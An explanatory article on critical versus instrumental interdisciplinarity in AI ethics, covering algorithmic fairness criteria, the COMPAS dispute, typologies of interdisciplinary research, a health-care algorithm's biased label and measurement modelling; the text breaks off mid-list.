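# Critical interdisciplinarity in AI ethics: bringing in social science and the humanities, and the obstacles to it

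## Why are social scientists and humanities scholars asked to help with AI ethics?

In critical interdisciplinarity in AI ethics, social scientists, humanities scholars and AI researchers together question a project's concepts and aims, including the problem it was meant to solve. This differs from instrumental interdisciplinarity, in which researchers borrow from neighbouring fields to serve goals their own field already has. AI ethics is the study of the moral and social questions that artificial intelligence raises, and of what developers, companies and governments should do about them.

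Most people who build AI systems trained in computer science, statistics or engineering. Since the 2010s they have increasingly asked scholars from other fields for help, often after a system turned out to produce worse results for some group of people. Knowing a little about machine learning makes it easier to understand what they want help with.

### How a model learns from past data

A bank might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has a table of past borrowers, with a row for each person and columns for details such as employment and credit history. Another column records whether the person repaid, which is called the label. During training, a program adjusts a model's numerical settings until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The bank then uses the model to predict whether new applicants will repay. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine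 Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe this as induction, which means drawing a general rule from particular cases in the hope that future cases will resemble past ones. The language models behind chatbots learn in a similar way from text, with the next word of a passage as the label.

Labels are often less reliable than they seem because they record proxies, measurable stand-ins for what someone wants to know. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but nobody can observe every crime, so the dataset holds arrests instead. An employer looking for "good employees" may have only managers' review scores. Social scientists call something that nobody can observe directly a construct. Operationalisation is their term for choosing a measurable quantity to represent it.

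"Proxy" can also mean a harmless-looking column of data that carries information about a trait the law forbids a lender to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of ZIP codes (US postal codes), which correlate strongly with race because of housing segregation. A model that uses ZIP codes can therefore turn away a disproportionate number of Black borrowers even if it has no access to race.

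### Statistical bias and societal bias

Statistical bias is systematic error, the gap between an estimate's average and the true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ. Barocas and colleagues imagine a retailer whose estimated delivery times are always a few hours too early. These errors don't cancel out on average, as they would if they fell evenly on both sides of the true value.

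Data can contain systematic error before anyone trains a model on them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses two sources of this error, unrepresentative sampling and measurement error. Sampling is unrepresentative in pretrial data because a court can find out whether a defendant commits a new offence before trial only if a judge released that defendant, so the training data omit defendants who were detained. Measurement error can occur in credit histories because immigrant communities have historically made more use of informal loans, which bank records miss, so the histories can understate how reliably someone has repaid.

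Societal bias, by contrast, consists of objectionable social patterns that data may record accurately. A bank's files may be correct and still show that Black applicants have, on average, less wealth and income than white applicants, in part because of past discrimination. A model trained on those files will tend to give Black applicants lower scores, even if it makes no arithmetic errors. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that crime could be measured perfectly. The data would then have no statistical bias, but they would still be biased in the moral sense because crime rates also reflect social conditions, including how the law defines a crime.

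The distinction between statistical and societal bias affects who can help. Statisticians know a good deal about sampling and measurement, and improving these reduces statistical bias. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that societal bias may have no technical solution.

### Fairness criteria, and why they conflict

Researchers test whether a system is fair using fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions on its decisions or errors across groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) sets out several for pretrial detention. Statistical parity holds when judges detain the same proportion of defendants in each racial group. Predictive equality holds when the false positive rate, the share of defendants detained among those who would not have reoffended, is the same in each group.

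A dispute over such criteria did much to start the research field. COMPAS is a commercial tool that many US states and localities use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the tool was fair by that test. Both findings can be true at once, as these invented numbers show.

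| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The same share of people rated high-risk reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the other group, because the groups reoffend at different rates. Soon after the ProPublica report, computer scientists proved that when those rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all three percentages.

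Which percentage a court should care about is a question for moral and legal philosophy, and the proof does not answer it. The proof also does not explain why the recorded rates differ or how far they reflect where police patrol, which are questions for people who study policing.

### A research field and its critical neighbour

Research on fairness, accountability and transparency took shape around such problems. *Four Years of FAccT* (Cooper, Kleinberg, Heidari and colleagues, 2022) describes the field's subject as the values in systems that combine technology and social arrangements. The field began with a series of machine-learning workshops. Its first full conference, then called FAT\*, met at New York University's law school in February 2018. The organisers announced more than 450 attendees and work from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law (ACM FAccT, 2018). According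 to ACM FAccT, the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting.

Critical study of data and algorithms developed alongside it but has older roots, which Abeba Birhane traces in an entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped to computerise banking in the 1950s, argued that computers let large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner criticised the idea that technology is a neutral tool. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished between bias that computer systems inherit from society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. Later books by Safiya Noble, on search engines, and Ruha Benjamin, on race and technology,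 reached a wide audience.

Technical research on AI bias and criticism of the industry were never clearly separate. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis products and found them least accurate for darker-skinned women. Critics of the industry drew heavily on this technical work. But some critical scholars think "algorithmic bias" is too abstract a name for racism or the abuse of power, and would rather stop using the term.

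### What each discipline asks about a system

Suppose a county court is about to adopt a risk score like COMPAS. A computer scientist will ask how accurate it is and which fairness criteria it meets, while social scientists and humanities scholars will start with different questions.

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology, would look at how the score was made and how courts use it. They might ask who decided that missing a court date was worth predicting, and what judges do when they disagree with the score.

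A sociologist would ask how the score sorts people, and who gains or loses by it. Sarah Brayne brought this sort of question to her close study of the Los Angeles police. As Alondra Nelson recounts in *Field Theory* (2026), Brayne found that predictive policing expanded surveillance of marginalised communities while shielding the officers who used it from accountability. Anthropologists also spend long periods with the people they study, and look closely at what things mean to them. Nick Seaver, for instance, traced the word "attention" from human psychology into the design of neural networks, where it names a way of weighing relevance.

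Historians ask where a practice came from and whether it is as new as its sellers suggest. Nelson cites W. E. B. Du Bois, who documented in 1902 how automation displaced Black craftspeople and eroded skills that their civic standing depended on. Philosophers ask what fairness requires and whether a court may hand this kind of judgement to a machine.

### The reasons people give for the invitation

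In *Four Compelling Reasons to Urgently Integrate AI Development With Humanities*, Chadès, McGrath and colleagues (2025) give four reasons to bring the humanities, social and economic sciences into AI development, drawn from discussions among 16 researchers from those fields and from AI. They argue that doing so makes AI projects more socially legitimate, helps ensure that they have a meaningful impact, makes them more credible, and builds the capabilities of everyone involved, including AI developers.

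These reasons come from people who already believed in the collaboration enough to take part in it, and they are arguments rather than measured effects. Legitimacy, impact and credibility also benefit the AI project, so a team could want all three without wanting to hear that its project is a bad idea.

A more recent argument is that generative systems work through language and cultural interpretation, which humanities scholars and social scientists have long studied. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026), a position paper that grew out of round-table discussions in Gothenburg, therefore treats their skills as part of designing and governing these systems, and recommends involving these scholars early.

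Nelson, a sociologist who served as acting head of the White House science office, argues for a broader role. Social scientists, in Nelson's view, can put what seems unprecedented into historical perspective, trace how individual lives connect with large structures, start from the people whom a technology affects most, and insist that present arrangements could be different. Nelson also warns that scholars who wait until AI systems are entrenched will be left to record the damage. The essay is more a programme for social science than a test of what it has achieved, but it includes some practical work. With the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta, Nelson checked how five widely used chatbots answered questions about US elections and found that they routinely gave inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

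Chadès and colleagues describe how an AI project benefits from inviting social scientists and humanities scholars to take part. Nelson describes work that social scientists would do whether or not it benefited a project, and concludes that nobody should leave ethical questions about AI to technologists alone.

### Moral philosophy, or something wider?

Humanities scholars have had their own debate about what their fields contribute. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI, ran a series of essays on the subject. The series included *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence* by John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford. The Blog of the APA, a philosophy site, reprinted the essay in 2022.

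Tasioulas argues that people choose how AI develops, as they did with nuclear power, and that their choices rest on values whether or not they notice. But scientists, economists and governments, he argues, favour too narrow an account of those values. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, for example, treats the right action as the one that best satisfies human preferences overall. Tasioulas objects that adding up preferences can override individual rights, and that some preferences are racist or sexist.

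In a humanistic ethics, by contrast, many values would count, procedures would matter as well as outcomes, and people would take part in decisions. To show why procedures matter, Tasioulas compares two uses of AI. A cancer patient may want the most accurate diagnosis and not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. A defendant has reason to object to a robot judge, even one that sentences more consistently than a human, because it does not share in human solidarity and cannot be held to account as a human judge can.

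Alison Powell, a media and communications scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021) that ethics in technology companies has mostly meant working out what powerful people ought to do, which leaves their power unchanged. The humanities can help people imagine arrangements that do not yet exist, the "otherwises" of the title. JUST AI, the network Powell directs, commissioned science-fiction writers to work with researchers on subjects such as care, intimacy and racial justice.

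Powell would also replace Tasioulas's "procedures" with "practices", because a procedure is set in advance and people can go through it passively. Practices are what people do and how they make sense of it. JUST AI's survey of ten years of publications supports the case for involving many disciplines. Papers using ethical terms came from geography, law, anthropology, health, English and history as well as from philosophy and computer science. The survey does not show whether AI developers pay attention to this work.

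Tasioulas and Powell are closer in their views than they sound in the exchange. Tasioulas states that the arts and humanities in general deal with ethics, "not just philosophy", and thinks philosophers have become too formal and should learn from history, classics and fiction. They still differ on the main work of a humanities scholar, which for Tasioulas is reasoning about ends and for Powell is observing practices and opening up alternatives.

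Powell's answer depends partly on Tasioulas's. A novelist can portray a court without risk scores, but someone still has to argue that such a court would be better, and that argument will appeal to values such as justice. Powell seems to accept this, having asked in the reply that work on ethical practice include justice.

### What the invitation leaves open

Mitchell and colleagues point out that much technical work on fairness takes as given the goal of the system, the people subject to it, and the options open to the decision-maker. In the court example, the goal is to predict who will fail to appear, the people are those the police have arrested, and the options are usually to release or detain. A philosopher could help the court choose a fairness criterion within those limits, and a sociologist could explain what is wrong with the arrest data. This help would be useful, but it would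 not change the court's plan to buy a risk score.

But a social scientist or humanities scholar might ask why people miss their court dates. Some have no transport or childcare, and some forget. The court could then pay for the bus, look after the children or send text reminders, and it might have less need to predict who will miss a date. This changes the problem formulation, the decision about what the problem is, which also determines which solutions and experts count as relevant.

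Some invitations seem to allow social scientists and humanities scholars to question the basic assumptions of computing. A white paper from the US computing research community, *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (2020), expresses the hope that the social sciences and humanities will help reframe basic questions in computation, and calls for computer scientists to ask whether something should be done as well as whether it can be. Doing AI Differently, an initiative in which the University of Edinburgh is a partner, aims to have humanities scholars work with engineers and challenge the core assumptions of AI design. Other invitations are for help with fixing harmful or biased AI. Sloane and Moss, in *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), observed that technologists were turning to social scientists for this help, and argued that technologists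 should make fuller use of them.

Friction is likely in either case. *Interdisciplinarity*, an essay on collaboration around digital technology, anticipates heated debates between computer scientists who want to solve what they define as technical problems and colleagues who find the definition too narrow. An invitation to help with ethics seldom specifies whether, in such debates, the invited scholars may redefine the problem or only help solve it.

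## What makes interdisciplinary work critical rather than instrumental?

Collaborators can question a project's aims in critical interdisciplinary work, but take them as given in instrumental work. Scholars of interdisciplinarity draw this distinction in different ways, and some think it matters less than whether the disciplines have integrated their knowledge.

### Klein's four contrasts

Scholars have classified work across disciplines since at least 1970, when they drew up the first major scheme for a conference co-sponsored by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Julie Thompson Klein compared that scheme with its successors in *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity* (2017) and identified four main contrasts.

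One distinction is between juxtaposing disciplines and integrating them. In multidisciplinary work, disciplines contribute side by side without changing their concepts or methods. Klein's example is conferences and publications in which specialists take turns discussing a shared topic. A handbook of AI ethics with separate chapters by a lawyer, a philosopher and a computer scientist would usually be multidisciplinary too. Klein thinks such work is valuable because it widens the knowledge available to a project. In interdisciplinary work, disciplines interact enough to combine or alter their concepts, methods or questions.

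Interdisciplinary work can also be methodological or theoretical. In methodological work, researchers borrow a method or concept from another field to get better results in their own, as education researchers did with psychological tests. In theoretical work, they build a framework that several fields share. For example, Klein describes a Finnish project that set out to combine psychology and medicine in one theory of how mental stress leads to heart disease. Earlier studies had looked for correlations between the disease and single stress factors or personality traits.

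Bridge building connects disciplines that remain whole, while restructuring combines parts of several disciplines into a new field, as the founders of women's studies did.

Instrumental interdisciplinary work serves the needs of a discipline, a market or a nation. Critical scholars question the dominant structure of knowledge in order to transform it, and they ask about value and purpose, which instrumental work leaves out.

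Disciplines can work together closely without their work being critical. In the Manhattan Project, physicists, chemists, engineers and mathematicians worked as a team to build the atomic bomb, a goal the government had set. Klein cites them as a case of real cooperation, but Klein's earlier chapter, *A Conceptual Vocabulary of Interdisciplinary Science*, also names the project as one that strengthened the instrumental view of interdisciplinary research. An AI company could likewise have philosophers and engineers work closely together for years without letting either group question the product.

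### Whose goals the work serves

Klein takes a political version of the contrast from Mark Kann, who in 1979 described three positions on interdisciplinary explanation. Conservative elites want it to solve social and economic problems and are not interested in questions about the nature of knowledge. Liberal academics want universities to make room for it but stay based in the existing structure. Radical dissidents challenge that structure and demand that research respond to the needs of oppressed and marginalised groups.

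The sociologist Peter Weingart called interdisciplinary work that serves the marketplace and the nation "strategic or opportunistic." Such work is close to what Kann's conservatives want. According to Klein, it gained priority in the 1980s in areas of economic competition such as computers and biotechnology. It can do a lot of good, even though "opportunistic" sounds like a rebuke. For instance, a government may want safer medicines, and a company may make money by developing them.

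Klein's earlier chapter adds a test that is easier to apply, which is whether a project leaves disciplines and institutions intact. Instrumental projects do so while making room for problem solving, whereas critics want to rebuild them. A technology company that hires a sociologist for its ethics team has made room for sociology, but its engineers may go on defining problems exactly as before.

Klein warns that the two forms often mix, particularly in research on health and the environment. In medicine, for example, the sociologist Bryan Turner saw both. When people treated interdisciplinary work as a short-term solution to economic and technological problems, they concentrated on reliability, efficiency and commercial value. Researchers in social medicine and the sociology of health instead developed an account of illness that included psychological, social and ethical factors, and criticised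 the standard biomedical model for leaving these out. They could criticise the model and still want to treat patients. It therefore makes sense to ask which assumptions a team has questioned and which it has accepted, rather than to label the whole project critical or instrumental.

### Solving a problem without questioning it

In *Philosophy of Interdisciplinarity* (2022), the philosopher Jan Schmidt argues that research on a serious social problem is not critical simply because of its subject, since problem-solving alone is not reflexive. Research is reflexive when researchers examine their own assumptions and purposes. A team can work on a problem without asking how it arose or which values shaped the way it was described.

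Schmidt says the instrumentalist view assumes that the problem is given, that methods matter most, that a final solution is possible, and that goals and values lie outside science. Schmidt uses "solutionism" to mean the belief that problems can be solved for good.

The main evidence against the instrumental view comes from environmental problems. Asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons and nuclear waste were all products of scientific and technical progress, so researchers who look only for technical remedies may create new problems. Schmidt wants them to study how science helps to produce such problems, and to change the goals of research where necessary. The argument is strongest for problems like climate change that have no final solution, and weaker for small, well-understood problems, such as a confusing question on a form.

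Instrumentalists can reply that separating facts from values helps people distinguish a goal from the means of reaching it and from the results. A statistician can measure a model's error rate without first deciding whether anyone should use the model. Schmidt acknowledges that some scholars defend the separation this way, but doubts that they are right. Schmidt also cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who rejected any fundamental divide between facts and values but accepted that people can distinguish them for a particular purpose. Putnam's position seems to be enough for Schmidt's argument. The statistician can set values aside while measuring, as long as someone on the project considers them when deciding what the measurement is for.

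In *A Philosophical Framework for Inter- and Transdisciplinarity* (2024), Schmidt sorts interdisciplinary work by whether it concerns objects, theories, methods or problems. In this scheme, problem-oriented work can be either critical-reflexive or instrumentalist, while the other three types share an instrumentalist view. The division seems too tidy. Klein reports that a growing number of academics in the humanities and social sciences cross disciplines explicitly to take disciplinary knowledge apart, and they can do that through theory without starting from a practical problem.

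The sociologist Celia Lury, like the philosopher Patrice Maniglier, treats problems as central to how disciplines meet. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, quotes Lury's description of interdisciplinary methods as channels for "relations of interference", in which researchers explore and exploit differences and inequalities between disciplines. As Zajko explains it, the emphasis is on constituting a problem in a new way rather than finding a new solution to the old one. Zajko, also a sociologist, applies this idea to AI and sees a tension between critical work that sets its own agenda and instrumental work on economic and technical problems.

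Interdisciplinary work can interfere with other research without being hostile to it. Lury, who founded a centre for interdisciplinary methods at the University of Warwick, called it "a kind of 'irritator'" in a conversation with Martín Tironi and Renato Bernasconi for *The Social Life of Methods as Epistemic Objects* (2020). The centre's staff keep asking other researchers why they haven't considered something. But Lury also wants the staff to build bridges, and she tries not to define their work by its enemies.

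Much of this questioning concerns methods, which Lury regards as practices rather than tools. A focus group, for example, does not work the same way everywhere, so researchers should ask what happens when they use one with particular people, on a particular question, in a particular place. Someone could also ask whether a fairness criterion such as equal error rates means the same thing in a bank, where an applicant may be wrongly denied a loan, as in a court, where a defendant may wrongly lose their freedom.

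### How disciplines relate, and why they meet

For the typology in *Logics of interdisciplinarity*, Barry, Born and Weszkalnys (2008) drew on an eighteen-month study of people at work, whereas typologies often come from comparing definitions. The study covered ten cases in three fields. In environmental and climate research, they studied three institutes in Britain, the United States and Germany. For ethnography in the IT industry, the close observation of how people live with and use technology, they studied three corporations and a university institute in California. The remaining cases came from art-science, where artists and scientists work together, and included a laboratory in Australia and British funding programmes.

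They distinguish three modes in which disciplines relate to each other. In the integrative-synthesis mode, disciplines combine their knowledge on fairly equal terms. In the subordination-service mode, the division of labour is hierarchical, and one discipline supplies what another lacks. Climate scientists might, for instance, bring in social scientists only to explain finished results to the public. In the agonistic-antagonistic mode, the work grows out of argument with existing disciplines or opposition to their limits. "Agonistic" here suggests a struggle that can be productive.

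The modes do not match the usual labels one to one. Of the three, only service relations can occur in multidisciplinary work, because its disciplines neither combine, as synthesis requires, nor challenge one another's ideas, as agonism requires. Agonism can also occur in transdisciplinary work, a loose term for research that goes beyond the disciplines altogether, often by including people outside universities. All three modes can occur in interdisciplinary work, so a funder who asks for an "interdisciplinary" AI project has not specified whether the sociologists will be partners, assistants or opponents.

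Barry and colleagues also identify three logics, or reasons for bringing disciplines together. Under the logic of accountability, interdisciplinary research is a way to make science answerable to society. Under the logic of innovation, it brings research closer to the development of new products and services. Ontology is the study of what exists, and researchers who follow the logic of ontology want to change the objects and relations of their research, including their idea of what they are studying. The three logics depend on one another and combine differently in each field, but none can replace the others.

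The agonistic mode is the closest of the three to critical interdisciplinarity, but they aren't the same. An ethnographer at a technology company might argue fiercely with engineers about how people use phones, even though her job is to help sell them. The argument would change how the engineers think about users, but not the purpose of the work.

The study shows that people collaborate in these ways, but not how often they do or which mode produces better research. None of its cases was an AI ethics project. Barry and colleagues also acknowledge that their account of the logic of ontology is partly a reflection on the reasons for their own work.

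Others have since brought these ideas to AI, including Alexander Mussgnug, who has used such types to examine applied AI. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025), a paper on the design of AI interfaces, criticizes AI researchers for often treating social and cultural considerations as supplements to technical work. As an alternative to service and synthesis, it calls for "ontological" interdisciplinarity, a term it extends to cover changes in research cultures and methods as well as in the objects of study. In the 2008 scheme, however, ontology is a reason for collaborating, while service and synthesis are ways of arranging a collaboration. A team could therefore set out to change what it studies and still treat its sociologists as assistants.

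### Is integration the real test?

Many scholars would judge interdisciplinary work by whether it integrates disciplines, whatever its purpose. Klein cites a literature review by Lisa Lattuca, who found that most definitions treat integration as the "litmus test", although scholars in fields that prioritize critique dispute this. *Epistemological or Political?* (Madsen, 2018) describes the US National Academies' definition as one of the most frequently cited. It defines interdisciplinary research as work that integrates information, methods, concepts or theories from two or more disciplines to advance basic understanding or to solve problems beyond the scope of a single discipline.

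There is a good case for testing interdisciplinary work by whether it contains ideas that no single discipline could have supplied. An outsider can check this in the finished work, but it is harder to check whether a team has really questioned its purposes. A team of critics may also produce only a list of objections. Laursen and O'Rourke, who analyse how collaborators combine their reasoning, quote Klein's remark that all interdisciplinary work would benefit from closer attention to integration.

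But integration can hide disagreements that people could learn from. *Discipline as Method*, a preprint that draws on STS, argues that supporters of integration often see differences between disciplines mainly as barriers. It regards disciplines as established methods that help create the things they explain. If so, an economist and an anthropologist who study poverty may not be describing the same thing, and merging their accounts could lose what each had found. The Manhattan Project suggests another limit, because its scientists could integrate a great deal of knowledge without settling whether anyone should build a bomb.

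Dorte Madsen asks whether the two camps could agree, and compares two texts with opposing positions. Bruun and colleagues (2005) treat integration as essential, while Frickel, Albert and Prainsack (2016) do not, and question the assumption that interdisciplinary knowledge is better than disciplinary knowledge. Madsen finds that the texts disagree about two separate matters.

Madsen thinks the positions on integration can be reconciled. Frickel and colleagues don't require integration or rule it out, so integrated research can be one kind of interdisciplinary research.

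Madsen sees no compromise between two views of how interdisciplinary research relates to the disciplines. Bruun and colleagues use "interdisciplinary" in a narrow sense, for research that integrates disciplines, and in a broad sense, for any research that involves several fields. In Madsen's analysis, the broad sense means little more than "not disciplinary", so anyone who uses it sets interdisciplinary research against the disciplines. Frickel and colleagues think that disciplinary and interdisciplinary research both keep changing, and Madsen reads them as treating the two as complementary. Nobody can consistently define interdisciplinary research by its opposition to disciplines and also regard disciplines as its partners.

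Madsen argues that the word "interdisciplinary" is convenient in politics because it has so little content that people can use it to mean whatever they need. Weingart had noticed scientists relabelling their projects as interdisciplinary to fit in, and Madsen thinks they can do this because the word means so little. Its lack of content also helps explain why people keep calling disciplines "silos", despite evidence that ideas often move between them.

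Madsen reads only two texts in detail, so the analysis shows how the positions fit together logically rather than how many scholars hold them. It doesn't directly address the contrast between critical and instrumental work, but it suggests that supporters of critical interdisciplinarity need not reject integration, since a team can both combine its members' concepts and question its purpose. Critics who want to abolish disciplines have a harder position to defend, because a sociologist who challenges a computer scientist's idea of bias is relying on what sociologists have learned about inequality.

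### An invented example: a less biased fraud model

A hypothetical city uses a model to decide which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. The model learned from past investigations, each labeled with whether investigators found that the city had overpaid. A review shows that it wrongly flags immigrants twice as often as other claimants. The city wants a less biased model and invites sociologists to join its data scientists. What the sociologists can do depends on which of the three modes the project follows.

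| | Subordination-service | Integrative-synthesis | Agonistic-antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the problem? | The city, before the sociologists arrive | The city sets the goal, and the team decides together what counts as fraud | The whole team argues about it, including whether fraud is the right problem |
| Whose concepts may change? | Only the sociologists', to fit the model | The sociologists' and the data scientists' | Anyone's, including the city's |
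| Who judges success? | City officials, by the fraud found and the gap in wrongful flags | Both disciplines, by standards they agree on | The team has to argue about this too, and may ask claimants |
| Is "do not build it" an allowed answer? | No | Only if a sound model proves impossible | Yes, from the start |

In the service version, a sociologist points out that many immigrants in the city work irregular hours, so their income changes from month to month. The model has been flagging these changes as suspicious. The data scientists add a column for irregular work, and the gap in wrongful flags falls by half. This spares many people a frightening investigation, and the team could do it within weeks. If the sociologist thinks the city shouldn't score claimants at all, they can say so or resign, but nobody on the project is responsible for considering that view.

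In the synthesis version, the team notices that the label "fraud" covers lies, honest mistakes by claimants and mistakes by officials. The sociologists know how complicated forms lead people into error, and the data scientists know which errors leave traces in the files. The team replaces "fraud" with three constructs and relabels a sample of old cases. The sociologists had blamed the forms for most mistakes, but they change their minds when they find in the sample that officials made many of them. The team may still advise against a new model if the model can't tell lies from mistakes. But it would object on the grounds that the model doesn't work, and the city would still be looking for people it had overpaid.

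In the agonistic version, a sociologist might start by asking why the city looks for people who receive too much, but not for those who never claim what it owes them. A data scientist replies that fraud takes money from the same budget that pays honest claimants. They propose checking a random sample of claims, because past investigations can reveal fraud only where investigators chose to look. The argument might lead to a simpler claim form, a model that finds people who are missing out, or the fraud model the city first wanted. The critics must be able to lose, because if they had rejected every model in advance, they would have fixed the answer as firmly as the city does in the service version.

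A real project might move between these modes, for instance by making the quick repair first and arguing about the model's purpose afterwards. Also, a team that is allowed to recommend against building something may still be ignored. The city might set up the agonistic team to look accountable to an angry public, hear the team's case for a simpler form, and buy the fraud model anyway.

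## What does borrowing from social science achieve, and where does it fall short?

Instrumental collaboration can reduce harm quickly, because a team can correct a system without first agreeing on whether anyone should have built it. People a flawed system turns away benefit as soon as it improves, while an argument about its purpose may take years or change nothing. Outsiders can also check the result by comparing the system's decisions before and after the correction. In US health care, for example, researchers found that an algorithm was passing over sick Black patients and worked with its manufacturer on a correction.

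### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these algorithms, based on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

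The developers assumed that the patients who most needed care would gain most from the programme. Need for care is a construct, which they represented by the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. This was reasonable, since insurance claims record costs well and care for sicker people generally costs more. The algorithm had no access to patients' race.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. The algorithm therefore tended to give a Black patient the same score as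 a healthier white patient. At the score where the hospital automatically selected people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

The team ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients were missing out. They swapped white patients just above the cutoff with less healthy Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

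No one had built a model that selected patients this way. In a more practical experiment, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between them. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
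| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

If a health system switched from the first label to the last, it would select fewer of its most expensive patients but more of its sickest, and nearly twice as many of the selected patients would be Black.

The manufacturer then repeated the audit on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in a test on existing records and does not reflect a change in who received care, though they hoped to include such improvements in a later version.

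The correction required an understanding of why some sick people cost less than others, but no new mathematics. The old label was a statistically biased measure of need, and the bias came from structural inequality. The new label reduced the bias but not the inequality. A patient who cannot get time off work to see a doctor would be more likely to be offered extra help, but would still be unable to get time off. The correction also did not change the number of places or the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most.

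### How measurement modelling works

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair outcomes arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. They propose measurement modelling, a standard practice in the quantitative social sciences, as a remedy. A measurement model is a statistical model that links a construct to observable data. Researchers who write one down have to state their assumptions, which they or others can then test.

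Even height requires assumptions. If h is a person's true height, each measurement ĥₙ equals h plus an error εₙ:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height, h. But on dating websites people tend to overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more than women. A researcher who assumed that these errors cancelled out would overestimate the average height of both groups, especially men. In the health-care case, the developers had in effect assumed that need equals cost.

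Social scientists check whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results for similar inputs. One experienced New York City teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year, though the teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system had a similar fault because it counted wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and therefore get less benefit.

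They also check validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds.

| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A measure of socioeconomic status should usually place a chief executive above a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and nothing else? | Arrest records miss many crimes and include false arrests. |
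| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | A teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by mistake? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Measurements of height should give some indication of weight. |
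| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded theories about the construct? | People with lower socioeconomic status should tend to have worse health. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers who fear a low score may teach to the test. |

Machine-learning researchers usually check how well a model predicts labels it did not see in training. The health-care algorithm did well by that standard because it predicted costs accurately. But its content validity was poor, since costs depend on access to care as well as illness. Its predictive validity was also poor, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

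No single check can establish that a measurement is valid. COMPAS, the court risk score, would probably agree with other tools that use arrests to represent crime, but this would show only that the tools share a weakness. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat validity as a matter of degree that researchers have to argue for. Their main examples are systems whose faults others had already exposed, so the examples show that these checks can explain a failure but are weaker evidence that a team would have found the fault in time.

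Jacobs and Wallach also apply the method to fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct because people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. In their view, the participants in the dispute over whether COMPAS was fair disagreed about values but argued as if the question were mathematical, which made it harder for the people most affected to take part. They also conclude that people should not use a measure if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. A team that borrowed the whole method could therefore end up discussing whether to use a system at all.

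### Evaluating generative AI

Generative AI has made measurement harder because developers now want to know whether a system reasons well or demeans people, and both ideas are abstract and disputed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating these systems is a social science measurement problem. Most of them work at Microsoft Research. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels:

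- the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a term
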